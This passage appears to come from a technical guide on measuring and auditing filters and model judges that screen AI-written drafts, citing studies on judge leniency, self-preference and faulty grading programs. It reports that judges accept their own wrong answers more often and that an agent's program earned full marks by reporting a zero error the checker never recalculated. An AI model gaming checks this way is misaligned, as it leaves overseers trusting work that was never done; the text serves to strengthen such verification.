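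An operator can also measure the rate directly by running the whole system on real requests and having people read what it releases. Drafts released after many rejections deserve extra attention, because repeated rejection suggests a difficult request. If people read a larger share of these drafts than of others, the operator has to weight the results to match normal traffic. The operator can also use the share of good drafts in this sample to check the precision ceiling calculated from separate error rates.

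A new writing model also calls for new measurements, as Iyengar's results for code and mathematics showed. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested difficult mathematics, also found that judges caught a weaker model's errors more easily.

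A judge may be especially bad at catching errors in its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were for all judges to catch, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

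This supports the worry that a model misses the same contradictions when judging as when writing, although answering questions about images is a very different task. It also means that testing a filter on faulty drafts from another model can overstate how well the filter works, so the operator should test it on drafts from the model whose output it will check.

### Auditing the filter itself

A filter can also be wrong because of mistakes in its rules or reference data. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to repair old programs or build new ones from specifications, and wrote hidden checking programs to grade the results. When they audited the checking programs, they found 28 defects, 24 of which had made the programs reject correct work and 2 of which had made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers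 had at first blamed the agent.

They recommend three checks, which also suit filters for text:

- **Test whether a correct answer can pass.** Liu and colleagues solved each task by the method in its specification and found four accuracy limits that this method couldn't meet. For a text filter, someone can write a draft that follows every rule and submit it. If a notice must stay under 100 words and include a 120-word safety warning, no draft will pass.
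- **Investigate failures that agree.** Three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference answer. The reference had used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Similarly, if drafts from several models all conflict with the village hall's timetable in the same way, the timetable may be out of date. But agreement isn't proof, since models can share an error. In another case, four programs agreed on an area and the reference was right, because two parts of the checking system measured area differently.
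- **Recalculate anything the draft reports about itself.** One task required a simulation of fluid flow. A program of 134 lines got full marks without simulating anything, after the researchers renamed one of its outputs. It used formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of zero, which the checking program accepted without recalculating it. A text filter should likewise count the words in a draft instead of trusting a line that gives the word count.

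The other false acceptance came from a rule that gave full marks to any program that passed at least 90% of its cases. Passing 12 out of 13 was therefore enough, even when the remaining case proved that a circuit design was wrong. A filter that accepts a report because 95% of its claims are consistent makes the same mistake, since a single contradiction makes the report faulty.

The ratio of 24 to 2 probably reflects how people find defects more than how common each kind is. Someone usually complains or investigates when a filter rejects good work, but bad work that it accepts looks like a success. Liu and colleagues, for example, cited the high scores on the fluid-flow task as evidence of real ability, then withdrew that claim after inspecting the programs. An audit that starts from complaints will therefore find mostly false rejections. The auditor has to read a random sample of the drafts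 that passed to find false acceptances.
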